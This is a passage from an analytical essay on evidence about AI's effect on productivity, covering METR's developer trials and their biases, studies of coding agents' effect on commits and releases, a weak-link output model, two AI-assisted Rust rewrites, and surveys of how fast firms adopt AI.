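These developers were unusually hard to help because they knew their code very well and worked on large projects, averaging 1.1 million lines, with strict standards that AI often failed to meet. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains for people starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code.

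Because the trial had only 16 developers, a repeat could also give a very different result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that, even with the same AI models, developers in a repeat trial could take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to almost three times as long. This assumes that the effect varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. The estimated chance that AI slows developers on average was between 66% and 79%. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI slowed programmers in general, even in early 2025, but better evidence that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

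The error gives a rough idea of how far to discount a survey. Developers believed in a speed-up of 1.25 when the real one was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the 1.4 to 2 in METR's later survey by the same factor gives about 0.9 to 1.3, which would turn an apparently large gain into a small one or none. This is only an illustration, because the later survey asked about the value of people's work, and its respondents were different people using much better tools.

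### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and 47 were new.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
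|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

A minus sign in this table means the work took less time, so developers were faster. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown, and the participant who described the social media habit used the opposite convention, in which a minus sign meant slower. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) corrects posts that presented the result as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so neither group's data rule out the possibility that AI made no difference. An 18% cut in time would also mean 22% more work per hour, rather than 18%.

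METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers abandoned tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed no such tasks.

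Coding agents also made working time harder to measure, since developers could run several at once or do other work while they waited. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes writing instructions and checking the result, and works on something else for the other 50 minutes. If the developer reports an hour, AI appears to have saved no time, but if they report ten minutes, it appears to have made them six times faster. Some of METR's participants said they had trouble deciding what to report.

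METR thinks that the true speed-up is probably higher than its estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

### The effect of missing tasks

An example shows how much selection bias, the error that arises when the cases in a study differ from those left out, can distort such a trial. A developer has work that would take 100 hours without AI. AI cuts the time needed for half of this work by 10%, from 50 hours to 45, and for the other half by 80%, from 50 hours to 10. All the work then takes 55 hours with AI, a saving of 45%.

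If the developer submits only the work that AI barely helps with, the trial will find a saving of 10%. Randomisation cannot correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that people submit. Recruiting more developers who do the same would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error. The error shrinks if the developer also submits some of the work that AI helps with more.

| Share of the high-gain work submitted | Saving the trial finds | Speed-up the trial finds |
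|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.11 |
| One quarter | 24% | 1.32 |
| Half | 33% | 1.50 |
| All | 45% | 1.82 |

So the bias is very large only if developers hold back most of the work that AI helps with. METR believes a minority of developers and tasks were affected, which limits the error. As a rough illustration, if the new developers, who saved 4% of their time in the trial, had withheld a quarter of their work, and AI would have shortened that work by 80%, their overall saving would be 23%, a speed-up of 1.3 times. That is well above what the trial found but far below the gains some developers report. The calculation leaves out developers who refused to join the trial, and they may gain the most.

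Records of AI use can have the opposite bias. Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code to put an upper limit on productivity gains. People tend to use an agent where they expect it to help, so transcripts overrepresent those tasks. In the example above, they might contain only the work that AI shortens by 80%, and treating that as the overall saving would produce an error nearly as large as the trial's.

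Even a correct figure for time saved can exaggerate the benefit, because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped. METR distinguishes between the speed-up on tasks people used to do, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. If the task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI is worth only five hours of the developer's time, nobody would have done it by hand. AI makes the task ten times faster, but the developer is better off by three hours, not 18. A trial that included every withheld task could therefore overstate how much AI helps.

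### Comparing one model with another

METR's February report listed several other designs, including a return to fixed tasks, which METR tried in November. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an AI model to a particular use. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could not choose the task, and none had to work without AI. METR counted only active human working time, which is easier to interpret when an agent can run on its own.

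People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 gave no benefit, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast, and if Opus 4.6 slowed them down, the gain from Fable 5 would be smaller.

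The size of the speed-up also depends on how quickly progress on the task levels off. As a hypothetical example, suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the program's running time by 50% in four hours and by 54% in eight. Anyone who reached 54% in four hours with Fable 5 would count as twice as fast, although their program was only slightly better than the others' at four hours. Many optimisation tasks follow this pattern, with the easy improvements coming first. METR describes the work as an unpolished pilot, and a single task of this kind is little evidence about the rest of a researcher's job.

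Earlier research found much slower improvement from one model to the next. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a successor to Merali's translation paper, found that each year of progress in the best models went with an 8% reduction in the time people took on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. At that rate task times would halve in about eight years, whereas METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months. A model can become able to do far longer tasks without saving much time on a short one if the person still has to read the material, decide what to do and check the answer. People had less of this work to do in METR's pilot, which used a task where an agent can test each change by running the program. Applying the pilot's 1.8 to office work in general would assume that most office tasks can be checked in a similar way.

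Comparisons with unaided work will get harder as fewer people are willing to work without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests estimating the unaided time instead and measuring only how long people take with the latest AI. For 50 tasks averaging an hour each, this would cost around $10,000 per new model, cheap enough to repeat often. But the result would depend heavily on the estimates. If the investigators estimated 80 hours for a job that would have taken 40, they would report twice the true speed-up.

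## From faster coding to finished software

A developer who saves an hour on a task does not always finish more software. They may spend the hour correcting the AI's mistakes, or the extra code may wait until a colleague has time to check it. Software is the best field for testing this because AI agents are further ahead in programming than in any other large occupation, and programmers' tools record almost every step from the first line of code to the published product.

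### The stages and the tools

Programmers save each set of related code changes, with a short description, as a commit. When a piece of work is ready, they submit its commits as a pull request. A colleague reviews the changes, may ask for corrections, and merges them into the main version of the project. From time to time the team packages the main version as a numbered release that users can install. For example, a programmer who adds a dark mode to a calendar app might write 400 lines in six commits and submit them as one pull request, and users would get the feature in next month's release.

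*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides AI coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete, which became popular with GitHub Copilot in 2022, suggests the next few lines as the programmer types. Interactive agents, which spread from early 2025, edit several files and run tests while the developer watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents, which followed in May 2025, take a written task from a developer, work alone on a remote computer and return a pull request for review. Some products, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can work either interactively or autonomously.

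Agents also let people do work they might not have attempted with autocomplete, a benefit that counts of commits or releases don't measure. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 GitHub developers who started using Claude Code. In the month they started, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an earlier average of 0.9. About two-thirds of the increase remained when Quispe and Xu excluded every commit that Claude had helped to write. They do not claim that Claude Code caused the increase, since a developer who decides to start a project in an unfamiliar language has a good reason to install an agent that month.

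### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used its tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar one who had submitted a pull request on the same date a year earlier. Apparent non-users from the same year would have made a worse comparison, because many were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

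| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

Pass-through, the share of a gain at one stage that carries over to the next, is low here. The last column adds up the other three, so its 180% for commits does not describe any single group of developers. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022, and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. The 30% for releases also includes nothing for autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases. Interactive agents alone give a fairer comparison, with 109% more commits and 20% more releases.

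People often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, which would inflate these numbers. To estimate this effect, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a software packaging tool with no AI in it. Docker's adopters were still making 23% more commits months later, so busy periods may explain some of the 109%, but probably not most of it.

The 109% is also an average of each developer's own percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three raises it more than a professional who goes from 20 to 32. The gain was 217% for the least active quarter of developers and 62% for the most active. Weighting each group by its earlier number of commits gives a rise in total commits of only about 70%.

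Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work too. A release can contain one small fix or fifty new features, and a team on a monthly schedule will publish at the same rate however fast it codes. If AI leads teams to put more into each release, the 20% estimate is too low. The estimate also ranges by tool from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for Codex.

App store data show whether people use the resulting software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026, and new apps on Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline. But the total use of each month's new releases over their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not increase in any of these stores.

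Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps reach hardly anyone. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Their conclusion may be a little too strong. If the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number with at least ten ratings still grew by a third. The extra apps may be poor, or users may have trouble finding them, and the data don't show which. If the problem is finding users, better coding models will not help much. App-store data also omit software that companies write for their own use or sell directly to other businesses.

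### Inside companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and submitted 23% more pull requests. The effects of earlier assistants, such as autocomplete and chat, were about half as large or less.

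Chen and Stratton measured finished output by counting the tasks and projects that teams marked as complete in Jira, a planning tool. The count increased slightly after firms adopted agents, but the change could be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The count would hide a gain if the tasks had become bigger, so they also estimated how long each task should take an engineer. They found no sign that the average estimate had changed.

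Code review delayed the extra work. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. A colleague's longer review therefore offsets some of the time that an agent saves the developer who wrote the change.

Chen and Stratton found much smaller gains in code than Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub, partly because they followed whole firms, where many engineers may rarely use an agent, while Demirer and colleagues followed individuals known to have used one. If agents raised each user's pull requests by 65% and a third of a firm's engineers used them, the firm's total would rise by about 22%, close to the 23% that Chen and Stratton found. The one-third is hypothetical, but the example shows that the two results may not conflict. The GitHub sample also includes many part-time developers, who have the largest percentage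 gains. But low take-up would shrink the gains in code and in finished work by the same proportion, so it cannot explain why finished work rose less than code.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) counted only pull requests that had passed review at Microsoft. Engineers using Claude Code or Copilot's command-line agent in early January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than predicted by a statistical forecast based on colleagues who used neither (confidence interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain showed no clear sign of fading. These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% reflects the benefit of adding a command-line agent, and the total benefit of AI could be larger.

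The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. In their data, Copilot's agent was associated with about twice the gain of Claude Code, but on GitHub, Claude Code's users had a much larger increase in commits. These differences probably depend a lot on who chooses each tool.

A company that pushed its developers to use AI had a larger increase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited AI use. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21.

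He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, and attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, and could come from better models, AI reviewers or something unrelated to AI. Even the 1.5 estimate is uncertain, since two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%. Adoption raised pull requests by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance.

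The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people an incentive to split their work into smaller pieces. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19.

The company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of merged changes, which suggests that quality did not suddenly drop. But the reversal rate would not reveal code that works today and is hard to maintain in two years.

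The table puts the four designs side by side.

| Setting | Whose work | Compared with | Pull requests | Finished output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | People who adopted interactive agents | Similar developers a year earlier | +65% | +20% (releases) |
| 718 firms | Everyone at firms that adopted agents | Firms that adopted later or never | +23% | At most +12% (completed tasks) |
| Microsoft | Engineers who adopted command-line agents | A forecast based on non-users | +24% | Not measured |
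| Company with a target | Developers who used AI | Colleagues in the same month | +46% | Not measured |

Both studies that measured anything beyond pull requests found that finished output rose by no more than about half as much.

### The weak-link model

Economists explain this pattern with weak links, which are slow stages that limit total output no matter how fast the other stages become. A restaurant that hires faster cooks will not serve many more meals if one waiter has to carry every plate.

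The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At zero, neither kind can replace the other, so the scarcer one determines output. At 1 or above, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and output has no ceiling. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next.

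To see what that implies, let *A* be the AI-assisted work, such as writing code, and *H* the work people do without AI, such as review. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, output is

*Y* = (0.5*A*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, *Y* is also 1. When *A* rises to 10, *A*⁻³ falls to 0.001, the sum in the brackets is 0.5005, and *Y* is about 1.26. Ten times as much AI-assisted work therefore raises output by only 26%. This is close to the maximum, because the sum cannot fall below 0.5 even with unlimited *A*. Doubling *A* would raise output by 21%. At an elasticity of 1, a tenfold rise in *A* would more than triple output.

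The equal weights are illustrative. Demirer and colleagues estimate a weight of 0.75 for the previous stage's output and 0.25 for human work, and they apply the formula five times, from lines to files, from files to commits, and so on up to releases. They fitted it to autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. Their version gives about 9% more releases from 228% more lines, compared with 10% in the data, and would give only 9.5% more even with unlimited code.

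This is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it may seem. Demirer and colleagues fitted two numbers to five data points and call the result suggestive. The data from the 718 firms don't settle the matter either. For a 30% rise in *A*, the equal-weight formula gives 11% more output at an elasticity of 0.25 and 14% at an elasticity of 1, both close to Chen and Stratton's limit of 12%. When the gain in coding is small, much of it disappears simply because coding is only part of the job, so a low ceiling would become obvious only when the gains are large.

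### Moving the bottleneck

The ceiling holds only while people do the remaining stages and do no more of that work than before. A team whose agents write the code can move its time to review. The table assumes that a team starts with half its hours on coding and half on the remaining stages, and can move people freely between them. It uses the equal-weight formula to compare keeping that split with choosing the best one.

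| Output per hour on AI-assisted work | Increase in output, same division of hours | Increase in output, best division of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 21% | 35% |
| 10 times | 26% | 103% |
| 100 times | 26% | 142% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 152% |

Moving people to the slow stages raises the ceiling from 26% to 152%, so there could still be a very large boom in software despite a weak link in coding. Real teams cannot move people this freely, because a good reviewer has to know the code and some programmers would rather write code than review it. The company with the doubling target would have needed about twice as many reviewers to keep each reviewer's workload the same.

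AI can also take over some of the slow work. In the equal-weight example with *A* at 10, doubling *H* as well raises output from 1.26 to 2.5. There are signs that AI has begun to take on this work. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the 9.5% that the fitted formula gives for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help prepare commits and pull requests, and they expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI takes on later stages. The switch to AI review at the company He and colleagues studied is another example.

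People who expect slow change can answer that removing one bottleneck leaves others in place. Beyond review, somebody still has to decide what to build, take responsibility when it fails and persuade customers to use it. The app-store figures fit this view, since more apps reached the stores but use did not increase. The disagreement is therefore about how many stages agents can take over with little human checking. Two large software rewrites from 2026 give some idea of when they can.

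### Two large rewrites

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5.

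Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, and tried them on three files. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents then translated the whole program in about two days, but none of it ran. They fixed some 1,600 compilation errors in about 12 hours, and spent most of the remaining time getting Bun's existing tests to pass. Two other copies of Claude checked each change for faults, without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Sumner monitored the output, and when a fault kept recurring, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

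Writing the code was therefore a small part of even this job. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, after it had passed every test on every platform, but was not yet confident enough to release it.

GitHub's rewrite of the program behind its Copilot agent took longer, about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the result as 800,000 lines of Rust and says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Engineers replaced the old code piece by piece, with automated tests and human review, and kept publishing new versions throughout. Microsoft also moved its Copilot Cowork product from Python to Rust while it was in service, according to *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026).

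*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that headlines credited GitHub's rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. That figure leaves out the pay of everyone who reviewed the work. GitHub merged the rewrite in 128 pull requests averaging more than 6,000 lines of finished code each, about a hundred times the size of the median pull request at the company with the doubling target. Reviewers probably relied on the automated tests for much of the checking.

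These jobs were unusually easy to check because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Nobody had to choose the features or guess what customers wanted. Bun also had more than 60,000 tests, which made over a million checks. Sumner's team had written the tests in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. People had in effect done much of the checking years earlier, when they wrote the tests.

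Even so, the tests missed some faults. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, or things that worked before and broke in the new version. The team has since fixed them all. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for instance, one kind of check always runs, while its Rust counterpart is removed from the published version, along with any useful work programmers had put inside it.

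The speed of these rewrites is weak evidence of how fast agents could build a new product, which has no older version to match and no tests until somebody writes them. Sumner says the Bun team would never have done its rewrite by hand, because that would have meant a year without new features or bug fixes. The rewrite was therefore worth less to the team than the year of work by three engineers that AI saved.

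## Estimating how fast organisations will adopt AI

Both of these rewrites took place inside companies that build AI, and most organisations use it far less. Forecasting the effect on a whole economy requires estimating how many organisations use AI, how much of their work they do with it, and how fast both are rising.

The number of users alone can be a very misleading measure of adoption. Suppose two law firms have 100 lawyers each. In one, every lawyer asks a chatbot one five-minute question a week. In the other, ten lawyers each spend 20 hours a week drafting with AI, and the other 90 never use it. A survey would count each firm as one adopter, although the second uses AI for 200 hours a week and the first for about eight.

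Hours of use can also understate adoption, because AI agents can work without constant supervision. If a clerk spends 20 minutes a week supervising an agent that settles 300 insurance claims, the recorded hours suggest very light use. The share of tasks a firm does with AI therefore also matters, as does whether the firm has reorganised its work or merely added a chatbot to its existing routine.

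### How many firms use AI

The official US figures come from a Census Bureau survey sent to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share of employers using AI at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 25.0% at the start of November 2026.

Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so a bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements would not have counted. By that measure, adoption rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, a US think tank. The reported rate rose to 17.3% two months later, mostly because the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function.

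The U.S. Census Bureau's survey has also given false signs of a slowdown. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a widely seen chart from September 2025 that appeared to show AI use falling at large companies. Under the wider question, use at firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. The Bureau then changed the wording again because of an executive order and now asks about "Super Intelligence", but the national rate barely moved.

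Other estimates are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but its data cover only businesses whose payments go through the finance company Ramp. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites both Ramp's figure and one from the consultancy McKinsey, more than a third of whose respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

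| Source | Who took part | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2026 | US employers | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for AI that month | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | Executives in four countries | The firm uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

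For forecasting output, counting people is more useful than counting firms, because a count of firms gives a three-person shop the same weight as a national bank. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. Employees also use AI without their firm deciding to adopt it. In late 2025, 41% of the US workforce used generative AI at work, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

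Forecasters often assume that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow at a steady rate. Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, before the latest change of wording, the Census rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, and the odds rose from 0.21 to 0.33. If the odds kept growing at that rate, half of US employers would be using AI around the end of 2028. This assumes that every firm eventually adopts AI. If adoption levelled off at 60%, it would reach 50% about a year later.

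Firms' plans have become a decent guide to AI adoption over shorter periods. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compares expected with actual use. In 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were.

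### How much they use it

The typical adopter still uses AI for only a few purposes. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of adopting firms used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. About two-thirds relied on it only to help people with their tasks, and 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

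Firms also plan to spend little on AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 US executives, mostly chief financial officers, conducted near the end of 2025. The median small firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, or $357 per employee. The median firm with 500 or more workers planned to spend $300,000, or only $258 per employee. Most of the money was for subscriptions, services and training.

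Among firms that buy a full corporate service, use is growing much faster than the number of adopters. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organisations. OpenAI employs three of the five researchers and paid the other two as contractors. Total output, measured in tokens (word fragments), grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among firms that were already customers in June 2025, so roughly half of the increase came from their greater use of the service.

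That is strong evidence of deeper use, but token counts are a poor measure of work, because a model that writes longer answers raises the count without helping anyone more. In early 2026, use also accelerated at the same time among firms that had joined at different times. A change in the product probably explains much of this, since firms learning at their own pace would likely have accelerated at different dates.

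Agents contributed little to this growth. ChatGPT and similar tools that answer one message at a time produced the overwhelming majority of the output, while OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced a small part. The most common uses were writing documents, technical computer work and drafting messages. These data end in March 2026 and cover only OpenAI's products, so they would miss a firm's use of Claude Code for programming.

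### What executives have noticed

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but their average use was only 1.5 hours. More than 90% thought AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% saw no effect on sales per employee.

The 1.5-hour figure may understate use by other staff. In the ChatGPT Enterprise records, executives sent fewer messages than other active users at the same firm, while people early in their careers sent eight or nine more a week than average. The survey's findings on employment and productivity are harder to dismiss, since executives have good reason to know their own firm's sales and headcount. But few could detect a 0.5% gain in sales per employee when sales rise and fall by several percent for other reasons. The survey is therefore good evidence against large gains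 at most firms by the end of 2025, but provides little evidence about small ones. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity gains in two ways. They asked executives how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. For example, if AI raised revenue by 1% and did not change employment, revenue per worker rose by 1%. The average gain in 2025 by this method was 0.6%. They also asked executives directly about output per worker, and the average answer was a gain of 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones. Executives thus perceived a gain about three times as large as their revenue and employment figures implied.

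Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is lagging behind real improvements because staff are still experimenting and better service takes time to bring in sales, a small-scale version of the productivity J-curve. They point out that the gains executives perceived in 2025 closely match those the revenue method implies for 2026. However, the 2026 figures are based on the executives' expectations, so executives who were simply too optimistic about AI would have produced the same match.

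Some of the perceived gain may also be real but produce no revenue. An accounts department that closes the books two days earlier has become more productive, but the company does not sell more. The programmers in METR's trial believed AI had sped up their own work when it had slowed them down, so executives who judge other people's work from a distance could easily overestimate the gain too.

### What electricity and computers required

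People who expect slow change would predict light use and small effects at this stage. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compares computers with electric power.

Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but David found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machines in American factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half, because factory owners gained little by scrapping steam engines and water wheels that still worked.

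The bigger gains came once each machine had its own motor, as Aghion and Bunel also describe. Factories could then be lighter, single-storey buildings, and one machine could stop for repair without stopping the rest. But owners had to put up new buildings to get these benefits, and engineers and managers had to learn how to design and run them. Expanding industries moved first because they were building new plants anyway. The productivity boom in manufacturing came in the 1920s.

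Computers required less construction but similar reorganisation. A wholesaler that moved its stock records from paper to a computer saved some clerical time. To reorder goods automatically, it also had to put barcodes on the stock, connect its system to its suppliers' and decide who could overrule the computer. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, nearly a decade after Solow's remark.

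How long a delay this history implies depends heavily on when one starts counting.

| Starting point | Productivity boom | Delay | Same delay after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public power stations, early 1880s | 1920s | About 40 years | About 2062 |
| Commercial computers, early 1950s | From 1996 | About 45 years | About 2067 |
| IBM's personal computer, 1981 | From 1996 | 15 years | 2037 |

The start of computer adoption could be dated to 1981, when ordinary offices could buy a computer, or to the 1950s, when the technology became available. AI's start date is also debatable, since firms used machine learning long before ChatGPT. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts that AI will need five to eight years instead of the fifteen that computers took. Messer founded an AI company and relies largely on its customers' experience, which is weak evidence for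 a forecast about the whole economy.

Electricity and computers are also only two cases, and forecasters did not pick them at random. Both are famous because a boom eventually followed. The comparison would leave out a technology that spread widely without raising national productivity much, or one that raised it immediately.

David's figure for motors measured depth, the share of factory power that came from electricity. The closest equivalent for AI is its share of working time, and 1.5 hours is about 4% of a 40-hour week. By that rough measure, AI at the start of 2026 was about where electric motors were in 1899, even though a much larger share of firms had tried it. Electricity's share of factory power then took twenty years to grow tenfold. If AI use everywhere grew as fast as token output did at ChatGPT Enterprise's established customers, it would grow tenfold in about 15 months. The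 true figure is probably between these, but the range is too wide to settle the argument.

### Will AI spread faster?

The best evidence for fast adoption is that AI requires little new physical plant of the firms that use it. To electrify, a factory owner in 1910 had to wait for a building to wear out or pay to replace it early, whereas a law firm can subscribe to an AI service immediately. In the 1990s boom, additional IT capital accounted for roughly half of the gain in labour productivity. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that additional capital accounts for only about 15% of the gain that firms expect from AI in 2026, because most firms rent the technology.

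AI adoption also requires new computing infrastructure. Technology companies are building data centres on a huge scale, and Carollo and colleagues report that demand has pushed up the price of memory chips. A shortage of computing power could slow adoption even at thousands of firms that don't buy chips themselves.

Falling prices probably affect adoption less than they seem to. By one estimate that Carollo and colleagues cite, better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. But the finance chiefs who had not invested in AI blamed untrained staff, immature technology, uncertain capabilities and privacy concerns. Lower prices solve none of these problems, and they don't guarantee lower bills either, because people may use more AI, as developers did at the software company that set out to double its merged pull requests.

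Those answers are also the most direct evidence that adoption will be delayed. Untrained staff need time to learn, and a hospital that worries about privacy will not give a model its patient records until lawyers and managers have agreed on terms. But an immature technology may improve quickly, and some firms that held back in 2025 would reach a different conclusion about the models of late 2026.

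Liability has hardly been tested as a limit on adoption, since most firms still use AI only as an aid. If an AI system drafts a contract and misses a clause, the law firm has to compensate the client, so it has reason to make a partner read every contract, even when the model makes fewer mistakes than a junior lawyer. Insurance or new law could change that, but a better model alone would not. The need to check AI's work can also slow adoption, though the evidence from software is mixed. Reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, but one company then gave much of its reviewing to AI.

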